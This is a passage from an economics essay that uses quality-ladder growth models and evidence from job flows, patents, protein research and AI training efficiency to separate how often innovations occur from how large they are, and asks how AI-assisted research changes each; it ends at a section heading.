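Suppose the number of lines grows with the population, so that the number of researchers per line is constant. A 1% rise in the number of lines makes each line 0.1% easier to improve, while a 1% rise in quality makes further improvement 0.05% harder. The two effects balance only if quality grows at twice the rate of the population. If the population grows by n = 1% a year, quality grows by 2% a year, and if n = 0, quality eventually stops growing. The Innovation Clock model avoids this result because higher average quality does not make lines harder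 to open or improve. Li considers the matter unsettled, since firms can invest in their ability to use outside knowledge, which might change the strength of the spillovers.

The economist Philip Trammell raises another problem in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If spreading research over more and more products has kept growth from accelerating, concentrating research on fewer products should make growth much faster. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), he calculates that permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would, under standard assumptions, be worth as much as making people about 100 times richer. He finds it hard to believe that every country and firm has missed such an opportunity, and concludes that the growing number of products is not the main reason growth has not accelerated.

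If Trammell is wrong and the opportunity is real, automated researchers could produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no more numerous or capable than human researchers were generations ago.

A model can avoid this conclusion if extra research on any one product soon becomes almost useless. Trammell finds it plausible that no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes, but he considers the evidence for such severely diminishing returns questionable. Partly in response to his criticism, Aghion and colleagues limit how fast any product line can improve. They assume that firms are currently below this limit. If AI brought firms up to it, more research could not improve existing product lines any faster, and further gains would have to come from new ones.

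## Measuring frequency and size in economic data

Most of the step sizes in the models so far are illustrative. Actual step sizes are hard to estimate because two improvements by a factor γ leave a product as good as one improvement by γ². If a phone battery lasts 21% longer than it did five years ago, its makers may have found one 21% improvement or two of 10%. More data on growth would not distinguish these cases, since growth depends only on the product I ln γ. Economists need a second observation that depends on frequency or size alone.

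### Counts, turnover and markups

The simplest approach is to count improvements. Suppose quality on a ladder grows by 1.91% a year and firms launch 0.2 new versions a year. Dividing growth by frequency gives a log step of 0.0953, which is a 10% improvement. Economists often count patents instead of launches, but patents and improvements don't always match one to one. If firms file two patents for each improvement, the measured frequency doubles to 0.4 a year and the estimated step falls to 4.9%. A change in patent law that leads firms to file more or fewer patents per improvement can therefore look like a change in the size of innovations.

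Turnover among firms is another guide to frequency. In the basic ladder models, leading firms lose their place exactly as often as innovations arrive. Job statistics give a rough measure of this rate, because a displaced firm cuts staff while its successor hires. But real firms also improve their own products, which causes little turnover. If they make half of all improvements, a ladder with 0.2 innovations a year changes leaders only 0.1 times a year. An economist who took turnover as the innovation rate would then estimate steps of 21% instead of 10% to match the same growth rate.

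Markups measure the size of innovations rather than their frequency. Under Grossman and Helpman's pricing rule, the leader charges γ times its cost, so a price 10% above cost implies a 10% step. With a step of that size, annual growth of 1.91% implies 0.2 innovations a year. But firms can also charge high prices because they have strong brands or few competitors, and a leader two steps ahead can charge γ² times its cost. The 27% average step that Minniti and colleagues calculated is based partly on typical markups. Estimates from job turnover and patents are much smaller.

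### Evidence from job flows

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) infers the frequency and size of innovations from changes in employment at US firms between 1983 and 2013. Its Census Bureau data cover most private businesses outside farming, including shops and restaurants. In the paper's model, firms raise productivity by improving their own products, improving and taking over other firms' products (creative destruction), or introducing new kinds of product.

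Different kinds of innovation leave different traces in employment. A firm that improves its own product usually grows or shrinks only a little. In creative destruction, a firm takes over a product from a rival. If the firm had one similar product before, it doubles in size, and the rival may close. In a simulation where firms only improve their own products, no firm loses more than a quarter of its workers in five years. In a simulation with only creative destruction, far fewer firms have small changes in employment than in reality. Garcia-Macia and colleagues look for the mixture that best reproduces the actual pattern of hiring, job losses, entry and closure.

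Step factors follow a Pareto distribution, as in Kortum's model. The estimated tail index is 15.3 for 1983–1993, so half of all steps are below 4.6% and one in 16 exceeds 20%. The index is 11.1 for the next decade and 17.4 for the last. These values are far above 2.8, the value at which research accounts for all productivity growth in Kortum's model, and they fit better with the statistical studies that put the index at 10 or more.

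The model divides time into five-year periods, and a product can improve at most once per period. The average step gives more weight to products with more workers.

| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per five years that a product's owner improves it | 69.1% | 70.8% | 76.9% |
| Chance that another established firm improves it | 9.4% | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Chance that a new firm improves it | 21.5% | 15.0% | 16.4% |
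| New kinds of product per existing product, per five years | 11.8% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Average step | 7.5% | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| Productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |
| Share of growth from creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Share of growth from own improvements | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

Creative destruction accounts for about a quarter of growth, and firms' improvements to their own products account for most of the rest. Yearly growth was 0.34 percentage points lower in 2003–2013 than in 1983–1993. Creative destruction and new kinds of product each account for about 0.16 points of that decline. Creative destruction became a quarter less frequent, and its average log step shrank by about 13%. Firms' improvements to their own products also became smaller but more frequent, so their contribution to growth barely changed.

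The three chances add up to 100% in every decade, so each product improves exactly once every five years, the most the model allows. The average step therefore equals the growth in the quality of existing products over five years, and two improvements of 3.7% within one period would count as a single improvement of 7.5%. The method cannot separate frequency from size within a five-year period. If AI made innovations twice as frequent without changing their size, this method would show an unchanged frequency and steps of about 16%.

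Markups cannot serve as a check because the model assumes they are the same for every firm. The maker of an old version would have to pay an overhead cost before competing, and it stays out because it expects to lose. The leader can then charge a third more than its cost, whatever the size of its last improvement. Applying Grossman and Helpman's rule to that markup would give a step of 33%, more than four times the 7.5% in the table.

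The job data are more informative about who makes the improvements, but the results depend on the choice of measure. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues track jobs over one year instead of five, the share of growth from creative destruction in 2003–2013 falls from 23% to 11%. When they use estimates based on manufacturing productivity instead of employment, it rises to 49%. They also assume that all changes in a firm's employment relative to its industry come from innovation, so they would attribute a firm's decline after its owner's death to creative destruction.

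The information and communication technology industry shows how job flows change when growth is very fast. Its productivity grew by 11.8% a year in 1983–1993, 26.4% in 1993–2003 and 10.0% in 2003–2013. The share of this growth from creative destruction, in which firms take over each other's products, rose from 17% to 36% and then fell to 15%. By these figures, creative destruction accounted for about half of the acceleration. Garcia-Macia and colleagues treat this result with caution, partly because their method assumes steady growth within each decade, while this industry's growth sped up and slowed down sharply.

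### Evidence from patent citations

In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, Akcigit and Kerr (2018) allow improvements to a firm's own products to differ in size from improvements to rivals' products. They study 23,927 US firms that received patents between 1982 and 1997, and use citations as a guide to size. In their model, later patents in the same technology are more likely to cite a patent if it represents a larger improvement.

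Citations measure the relative sizes of innovations but not their absolute sizes, because a patent might also receive many citations if inventors cite freely. To estimate the absolute sizes, Akcigit and Kerr also fit their model to growth of 1% a year, the entry rate of new firms, and the share of patents that build mainly on a firm's own earlier work.

They estimate that firms improve their own products by 5.1% at a time and rivals' products by 6.9% on average. About one in ten of the innovations on rivals' products opens a new area of technology, and these major steps average 11.2%. Each follow-up in the same area is about 7% smaller than the one before. After roughly ten follow-ups, the steps are smaller than a firm's typical improvement to its own product, and they stay that way until another major innovation opens a new area.

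In Akcigit and Kerr's model, using up an area of technology reduces the size of innovations, whereas in Segerstrom's it reduces their frequency. Akcigit and Kerr assume that follow-up innovations shrink at a constant rate and use the citation data only to estimate that rate, so the data do not test one model against the other.

Dividing each source of growth by its step size gives the implied frequency of innovation. Other firms improve a given product about once every 8.5 years, and its owner does so about once every 25 years. Together they make an improvement every 6.4 years. In the estimates from job flows for 1983–1993, owners improve a product much more often, about every seven years, and other firms do so about every 16 years.

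Акcigit and Kerr estimate that innovations on other firms' products account for 80% of growth, while Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate about a quarter. Part of the gap probably arises because Akcigit and Kerr include only firms with patents, and a firm may not bother to patent a routine improvement to its own product. A supermarket chain that improves its stores would appear in the job data that Garcia-Macia and colleagues use, but might never file a patent.

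The two studies' similar step sizes are weaker evidence than they seem. Both studies match growth of 1% to 2.3% a year, and in both a product improves every five or six years, so the average step has to be between 5% and 12%. Whether firms improve their own products or their rivals' also has little effect on the average. With Akcigit and Kerr's step sizes, the shift toward firms improving their own products between 1983–1993 and 2003–2013 would have reduced the average step only from 5.7% to 5.5%.

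### More researchers for the same growth

Productivity growth in rich countries began to slow about fifty years ago, even though spending on research kept rising. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb conclude in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each researcher now contributes much less to growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out their main cases. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6- to 24-fold.

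*Below the Surface* (2026) cites Bloom and his co-authors' estimate that growth per researcher in the whole US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Research effort rose about twentyfold over that time, so growth itself roughly halved.

Bloom and his co-authors call growth per researcher "research productivity", but it combines frequency and size. In the notation of the ladder models it is I ln γ/R, whereas research productivity, a, refers only to frequency. The chip figures have at least two explanations:

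- Steps are as large as ever, but each researcher makes one-eighteenth as many of them.
- Each researcher makes as many as before, but the steps are much smaller. Where one step used to double the number of transistors, it now takes 18 steps of 3.9%.

Any mixture of the two explanations would fit equally well. Both also assume that improvements in chips or crops reflect all the ideas researchers have. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not plant, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or think them too risky. Yields would then stagnate even though research was going well.

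### More patents per dollar of research

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth. It matches patents to records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. But the ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies relied on, similar to the older trend that Kortum and Segerstrom tried to explain. Listed companies have become less representative, since their share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%.

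Extra research also became more effective at producing patents. A firm that spent 10% more on research typically received 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the mid-2010s. The evidence is more mixed on whether firms now get fewer patents for a given amount of research. Fort and colleagues find a significant long-run decline in only two of 18 comparisons, but one of the two uses the most familiar measures, patents granted and research spending.

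The relationship between patents and productivity did not weaken either. In 1977–1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had about 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms' own patents do not explain rose until the early 1990s and then fell to about its original level. In a similar analysis of total sales, patents predict growth of 2% for 2007–2012, but the sales of patenting firms fell by 6%.

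These are correlations, and a firm that expects strong demand may both patent more and grow faster. But if the pattern is real, something other than firms' own research has slowed growth. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. They also measure sales only at US establishments, so they miss some of the return on ideas that American firms use in factories abroad. Asterisk attributes the slower growth to weaker competition, citing evidence that productivity growth within firms has held up while less productive firms have gained market share.

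The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the dispute to AI. If Bloom and his co-authors are right, faster growth requires more researchers, and AI could provide them. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers might produce plenty of ideas that firms then fail to turn into growth. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the Economic Innovation Group.)

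### Are the steps just smaller?

More patents without faster growth could mean that each patent represents a smaller improvement. In Fort's data, research spending roughly tripled while growth stayed fairly flat. If patents per dollar rose by half at the same time, there would be about 4.5 times as many patents for the same growth. A patent that used to represent a 10% improvement would now represent about 2.1%.

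Fort and colleagues give two main reasons to doubt that patents have become trivial. First, better measures of patent quality do not show a decline. Citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, both ended higher per dollar of research than they began, although breakthroughs surged with the spread of personal computers and the internet and then fell back. Second, a given increase in a firm's patent growth came with more extra productivity growth over time, when it should have come with less if patents had become trivial.

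Neither point shows that the average step is as large as it used to be. Breakthroughs can become more common while the average patent becomes less important, if minor patents multiply even faster. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on this question, includes Funk and Owen-Smith's study of 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. Their measure counts a patent as disruptive if later patents cite it without citing the work it built on. By that measure, the average patent became less disruptive.

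The productivity comparison is also limited because it uses percentage growth in the number of patents a firm holds. A firm that goes from 100 patents to 110 and one that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 both have 10% growth. If productivity rises by the same percentage at both, each new patent at the larger firm contributes a tenth as much to that growth. The relationship between patent growth and productivity growth can therefore stay stable even if innovations keep getting smaller.

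The estimated effect of a given percentage rise in patents roughly tripled between 1977–1982 and 2012–2017, so the gain per patent fell only at firms whose patent stocks more than tripled. Stocks could well have grown that much over 35 years, because Fort and colleagues keep old patents in the stock permanently. They also acknowledge that more research can lead to more patents each year without making the stock grow at a faster rate. In this respect, their results conflict less with those of Bloom and his co-authors than their paper's title suggests.

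According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of Fort's paper found that share prices rise less than they used to when the average company receives a patent. Smaller innovations would explain this, but so would faster replacement by rivals or lower profits from innovations of the same size.

### What patents miss

Firms keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them, and others, such as a better way to run a warehouse, are hard to patent. Fort and colleagues accept that such ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. Fewer than 1% of US firms have patents, but these firms account for 28% to 72% of sales growth, depending on the period.

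The mix of patents has also changed. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 30% in the 2010s, while the share going to software, professional services and other industries grew. A count that treats a software patent and a chemical patent as equal steps could rise or fall because of this shift alone. Fort and colleagues reduce the problem by following the same firms over time, but a firm can also change what it patents.

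Counting broken records measures innovation frequency without relying on patents. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) does this for nine systems in which successive attempts can beat the best result so far. All nine fall between Kortum's model and Howitt's version, in which the number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Records therefore become rarer per attempt, but more slowly than Kortum's model predicts. The counts measure only frequency, so innovation size would have to be measured by how much each new record beats the old one.

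## What AI-assisted research has changed so far

Economists could learn whether AI raises innovation frequency or innovation size by counting successive improvements to a technology and measuring the size of each, before and after researchers began to use AI. Few fields keep the records this requires, so studies of AI in science count papers, experiments or drug candidates and look for signs of how novel they are. AI development has better records, because developers test every new model and can measure how much computing power a new method saves.

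### More papers on narrower topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) compares natural scientists who use AI with those who do not. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognize AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as AI-assisted. Most of these use older machine-learning methods, so the results provide little evidence about today's language models.

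Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. The paper count is at best a rough guide to the frequency of innovation, because ten papers may report one improvement between them, or none. Citations are an equally rough guide to the size of innovations. By these figures, AI users receive 1.6 times as many citations per paper, which could mean that their contributions are larger or just that their topics are more popular.

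The difference of 3.02 times also doesn't measure the effect of AI, because scientists choose whether to use it. Those with big laboratories and good data may publish more anyway and be quicker to adopt new tools. Prolific scientists also have more opportunities to try AI. If AI had no effect and 0.75% of papers used it at random, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of having used it at least once, compared with 4% for a scientist with five. Hao and colleagues still find an advantage when they compare scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of the problem, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

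Each paper can be represented as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The breadth of a batch of papers is then the distance from its center to the farthest paper. By this measure, papers that use AI are 4.63% less broad than other papers. This figure compares two kinds of paper, not science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so science as a whole is unlikely to have narrowed by that much.

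The range of topics that research covers is distinct from how often innovations occur and how large they are. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms that combine more closely related ideas produce smaller innovations, but a thousand papers on one disease could each combine very distant ideas.

Hao also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. This result matters more than the previous one for a quality ladder, where each step builds on the last. Some of the papers that don't cite one another cover very similar subjects, which suggests that teams are unknowingly repeating each other's work. If so, the number of improvements has risen by less than the number of papers.

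### Protein research after AlphaFold

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is easier to study because it arrived suddenly and does one well-defined job. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost overnight.

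In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compare research on proteins whose structures had already been solved experimentally, about 8% of the 570,000 in a curated database, with research on the rest. AlphaFold2's predictions added little to what was known about the solved proteins but provided new information about the unsolved ones. Before AlphaFold2, the number of papers had grown at similar rates in both groups. Afterward, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible.

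This is good evidence of a change in direction, but it does not measure the frequency or size of improvements. The same figures would appear if the total amount of research stayed constant and some of it moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. A paper about a neglected protein can also be either a large advance or a small one.

Hill and Stein find much less change in the work that comes before and after this basic research. Laboratories still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points, especially for unusual proteins. Downstream, published tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein have not shifted toward proteins with newly predicted structures. These estimates are imprecise, cover only three years, and miss the tests that companies keep private. The findings are consistent with AI having removed one bottleneck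 in research while others remain.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, come closer to measuring both frequency and size. They count experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and compare proteins by how much of each chain AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, new structures rose by 41%. Follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those were mostly of proteins closely related to solved ones.

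The 41% is a change in the frequency of completed results. The evidence on size is less clear. Structures that show a known protein in a new shape, or attached to another molecule, became more common, while structures with new folds or from previously unsolved protein families became rarer. If size means distance from existing knowledge, the typical step shrank. But a drug designer may learn more from seeing a drug attached to a familiar protein than from a new fold.

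The 41% rise could be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding of no change in the total. If laboratories switched from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, the well-predicted group would gain relative to the other while the total stayed the same.

The conflict with *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is harder to resolve. The paper counts a structure as novel if, as of the previous year, the archive had no entry for that protein or any protein with a similar sequence. Before AlphaFold2, the share of structures that were novel was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change is concentrated among papers that cite AlphaFold and among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

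Different definitions of novelty may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share 70% of their sequence, so a protein that shares 60% with a solved one can count as novel. Mohnen and Gans's measure places the same protein fairly close to existing knowledge. The 4.4 points also depend on the assumption that the old decline would have continued in a straight line. The share could have stopped falling without any rise in first structures.

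Sun and colleagues also measure quality directly, which few studies of AI in science can do. Their measure, R-free, shows how well the finished structure agrees with the experimental data. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold score worse on R-free, but they also start from less precise data, and the difference disappears when Sun and colleagues compare structures with equally precise data. Scientists appear to use AI on harder proteins, with no loss of accuracy for a given quality of data. However, accuracy doesn't measure innovation size, since biologists may learn almost nothing new from a very accurate structure.

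AlphaFold may open up new targets even though Hao and colleagues find that AI research gathers where data are plentiful. Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool's effect depends on where it most improves the chance of success. A tool that helps mainly with well-studied problems makes distant ones relatively less attractive. AlphaFold2 appears to give its largest relative gains where earlier evidence was thin, and in Bazzichi's model firms attempt larger steps only if AI has this effect. Mohnen and Gans show that even AlphaFold2 can pull experiments back toward familiar proteins.

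### Drugs of medium novelty

*AI on Drugs* (Lou and Wu, 2021), an older study of the drug industry, measures both the number of discoveries and their novelty. Lou and Wu rated companies' ability to use AI from their patents and job advertisements, then counted new pairs of a drug and a biological target that reached preclinical studies, the stage before human trials.

Companies with more AI ability found more drug-target pairs. The gain was largest for drugs of medium chemical novelty, and smaller for entirely novel drugs and for follow-on drugs, which resemble existing ones. AI also helped less with diseases that had no existing therapy. Most of the benefit came from employees who understood both AI and drug discovery, because they could tell promising suggestions from spurious ones.

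The number of pairs measures the frequency of innovation, and chemical novelty is a rough proxy for its size. More drugs of medium novelty raise the average size if most other drugs are follow-ons, and lower it if most others are entirely new. Lou and Wu note that conventional discovery often yields only slight improvements, so the average may well have risen. But a novel molecule can work no better than an old one, and about 90% of drug candidates are never approved.

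These results come from AI before 2021, so they are a poor guide to its present limits. AI later helped in a case where the mechanism was unknown, with rentosertib, which acts on a target that nobody had linked to fibrosis.

### Small exponents and a famous proof

Results from the autumn of 2026 show how much the size of a discovery can depend on how it is measured. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published in October, gives faster methods for two classic computing problems. The first, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, APSP, asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

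The work needed to solve 3SUM for n numbers grew roughly as n² with earlier methods and now grows as n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves about 1.6% of the work, even if the new method adds no overhead. The saving would reach half only for a list of about 10^376 numbers. For shortest paths, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995, which saves even less.

The gains in speed are tiny, but the results are large advances in theoretical computer science. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. Both hypotheses have turned out to be false, so those arguments need a new basis.

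The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a clearer case of a large step in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026. A computer checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has measured any effect on economic output, and on a ladder of products, where quality means what users get, the proof's log step is so far zero.

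A count of AI discoveries would give each of these results the same weight as a minor lemma. It would be a fair measure of innovation frequency in mathematics, but multiplying it by the average innovation size in industry would not give a valid forecast of economic growth.

### A few large advances in AI, or many small ones

Innovation size has a more natural unit in AI training. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power has a step factor of 2. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that this training efficiency rises about sixfold a year. That rate could come from 4.4 improvements a year of 50% each, or from one tenfold improvement every 15 months.

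In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) look for the individual steps behind the algorithmic gains made between 2012 and 2023. They took a small language model, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most replacements increased the computing power needed by a factor of less than 1.5.

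The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, but all the changes together gave a combined factor of only 7.9. Log steps on a quality ladder add up, but adding the separately measured steps here would overstate the total log gain by about half.

An earlier estimate put the whole gain over the period at 22,000 times, far more than these small experiments can explain. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the difference to two changes that become more valuable as models use more computing power. One is the switch to the Transformer from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design for processing text. The other is dividing computing power better between building a larger model and training it on more text. The table gives their estimates at 2023 scale, with the log steps calculated from the factors.

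| Change | Gain in efficiency | Log step | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 5.86 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 8.12 | 100% |

This estimate covers eight kinds of change, so the average log step is about 1. In Kortum's model, that implies a tail index of 1, compared with estimates of 11 to 17 from US job data. The comparison is loose because eight well-known inventions are not a random sample and training efficiency is not the same as productivity. Still, it suggests that progress in AI has depended on rare large steps far more than progress in the average American business has.

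The table may omit many small improvements. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, overlooked innovations or errors in their own estimates could explain the gap. Even if small improvements accounted for the whole gap, the two large changes would still make up 72% of the total gain on a log scale.

The extrapolation is a bigger weakness, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the figures for 2023 assume the same pattern holds at vastly larger scales. A small error in how fast LSTMs improve with computing power would change the 352 figure considerably. The study also ends before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cites an estimate that their benefit is equivalent to a tenfold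 gain in computing power, which would make them another large step.

The formula g = I ln γ assumes that an innovation adds ln γ once, when it arrives, so it does not easily fit innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a Transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over an LSTM at the scale of 2017. By 2023 that advantage was more than four times as large, because developers were using far more computing power. Someone who assumed that every gain came from a new idea would see a steady flow of innovations in those years, even though part of the growth came from a single older one.

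The rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Some Transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. If developers train ever larger models of this kind, their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

Automated researchers could run thousands of small experiments cheaply, which should make minor improvements more frequent. But an invention that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. If most progress comes from such inventions, running many small experiments matters less than recognizing which ideas deserve an expensive trial.

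### One model, two measures of progress

Finished models are harder to compare than training methods because a model can improve in one respect and not in another. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses two measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. A capability index combines scores on many tests after training is complete. The figures for four OpenAI models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

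| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the index rose by 15.5 points while pretraining loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5 had by far the largest drop in loss, yet it scored lower than o1 on the index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and can improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

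In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to such comparisons. Calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which one point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The step from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 is 7 points and the one before it is 3, but that does not mean capability improved more than twice as much.

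The objection is strong against claims about the size of single steps in capability, but weaker against claims about efficiency, since halving the computing power needed for a task has a definite meaning. But efficiency gains also vary with the scale and the model chosen for comparison.

### Release pace and gain per release

Despite these limits, the dates and scores of record-setting models make it possible to roughly separate the frequency of innovations from their size. The research group Epoch AI lists these dates and scores for the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The table shows the first four models.

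| Model | Release date | Index score | Days since last record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | – | – |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 2.4 |

Over these seven months, new records came at a rate of about five a year and added 3.5 points on average. The size of each gain had little to do with the time since the previous record, partly because rival companies were working at the same time. Individual gains are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 2-point gain between them may not be real.

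Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The slower rate would result if records of 3.5 points came every seven months, or if records came at the same pace but added only 1.2 points each. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

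A release can combine many innovations, so the same research can produce larger or smaller steps depending on the release schedule. If a company finds 20 improvements of 5% each and puts them all into one model, that model is 165% better than the last. If it splits them evenly between two successive models, each is 63% better than the one before.

Companies also leave some models unreleased. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anyone who follows only public releases will therefore see fewer and larger steps than Anthropic's researchers do.

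### AI's contribution to its own development

The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main finding was that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate is that capabilities now improve about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

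METR confidently rules out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration and thinks that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's help with research. Kaplan's figures show that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which also suggests that compute was not the reason. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

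This is the most direct evidence so far that AI speeds up progress on a ladder, but it covers only the overall growth rate. Anthropic removed details about what is driving the acceleration from the published report because they might help competitors. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated.

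METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the largest steps still depend on people, AI has probably increased the frequency of innovations more than their size, either by finding smaller improvements itself or by helping people reach the large ones sooner.

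Zvi argues that the scores of the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, because progress has stayed fast since then. The public models alone could fit that reading. The difference matters for forecasts, because one large step can double a year's growth just as more frequent steps can, but it doesn't speed up the following year's growth.

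## What the split changes in growth forecasts

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth do not ask whether innovations become more frequent or larger. They use a single equation for ideas,

Ȧ = R × A^φ,

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it rises in a year, and R is research input. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R/A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, a constant amount of research produces constant growth. If φ is −2, each 1% improvement in technology means that keeping growth at the same rate takes about 3% more research.

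### What φ means on a ladder

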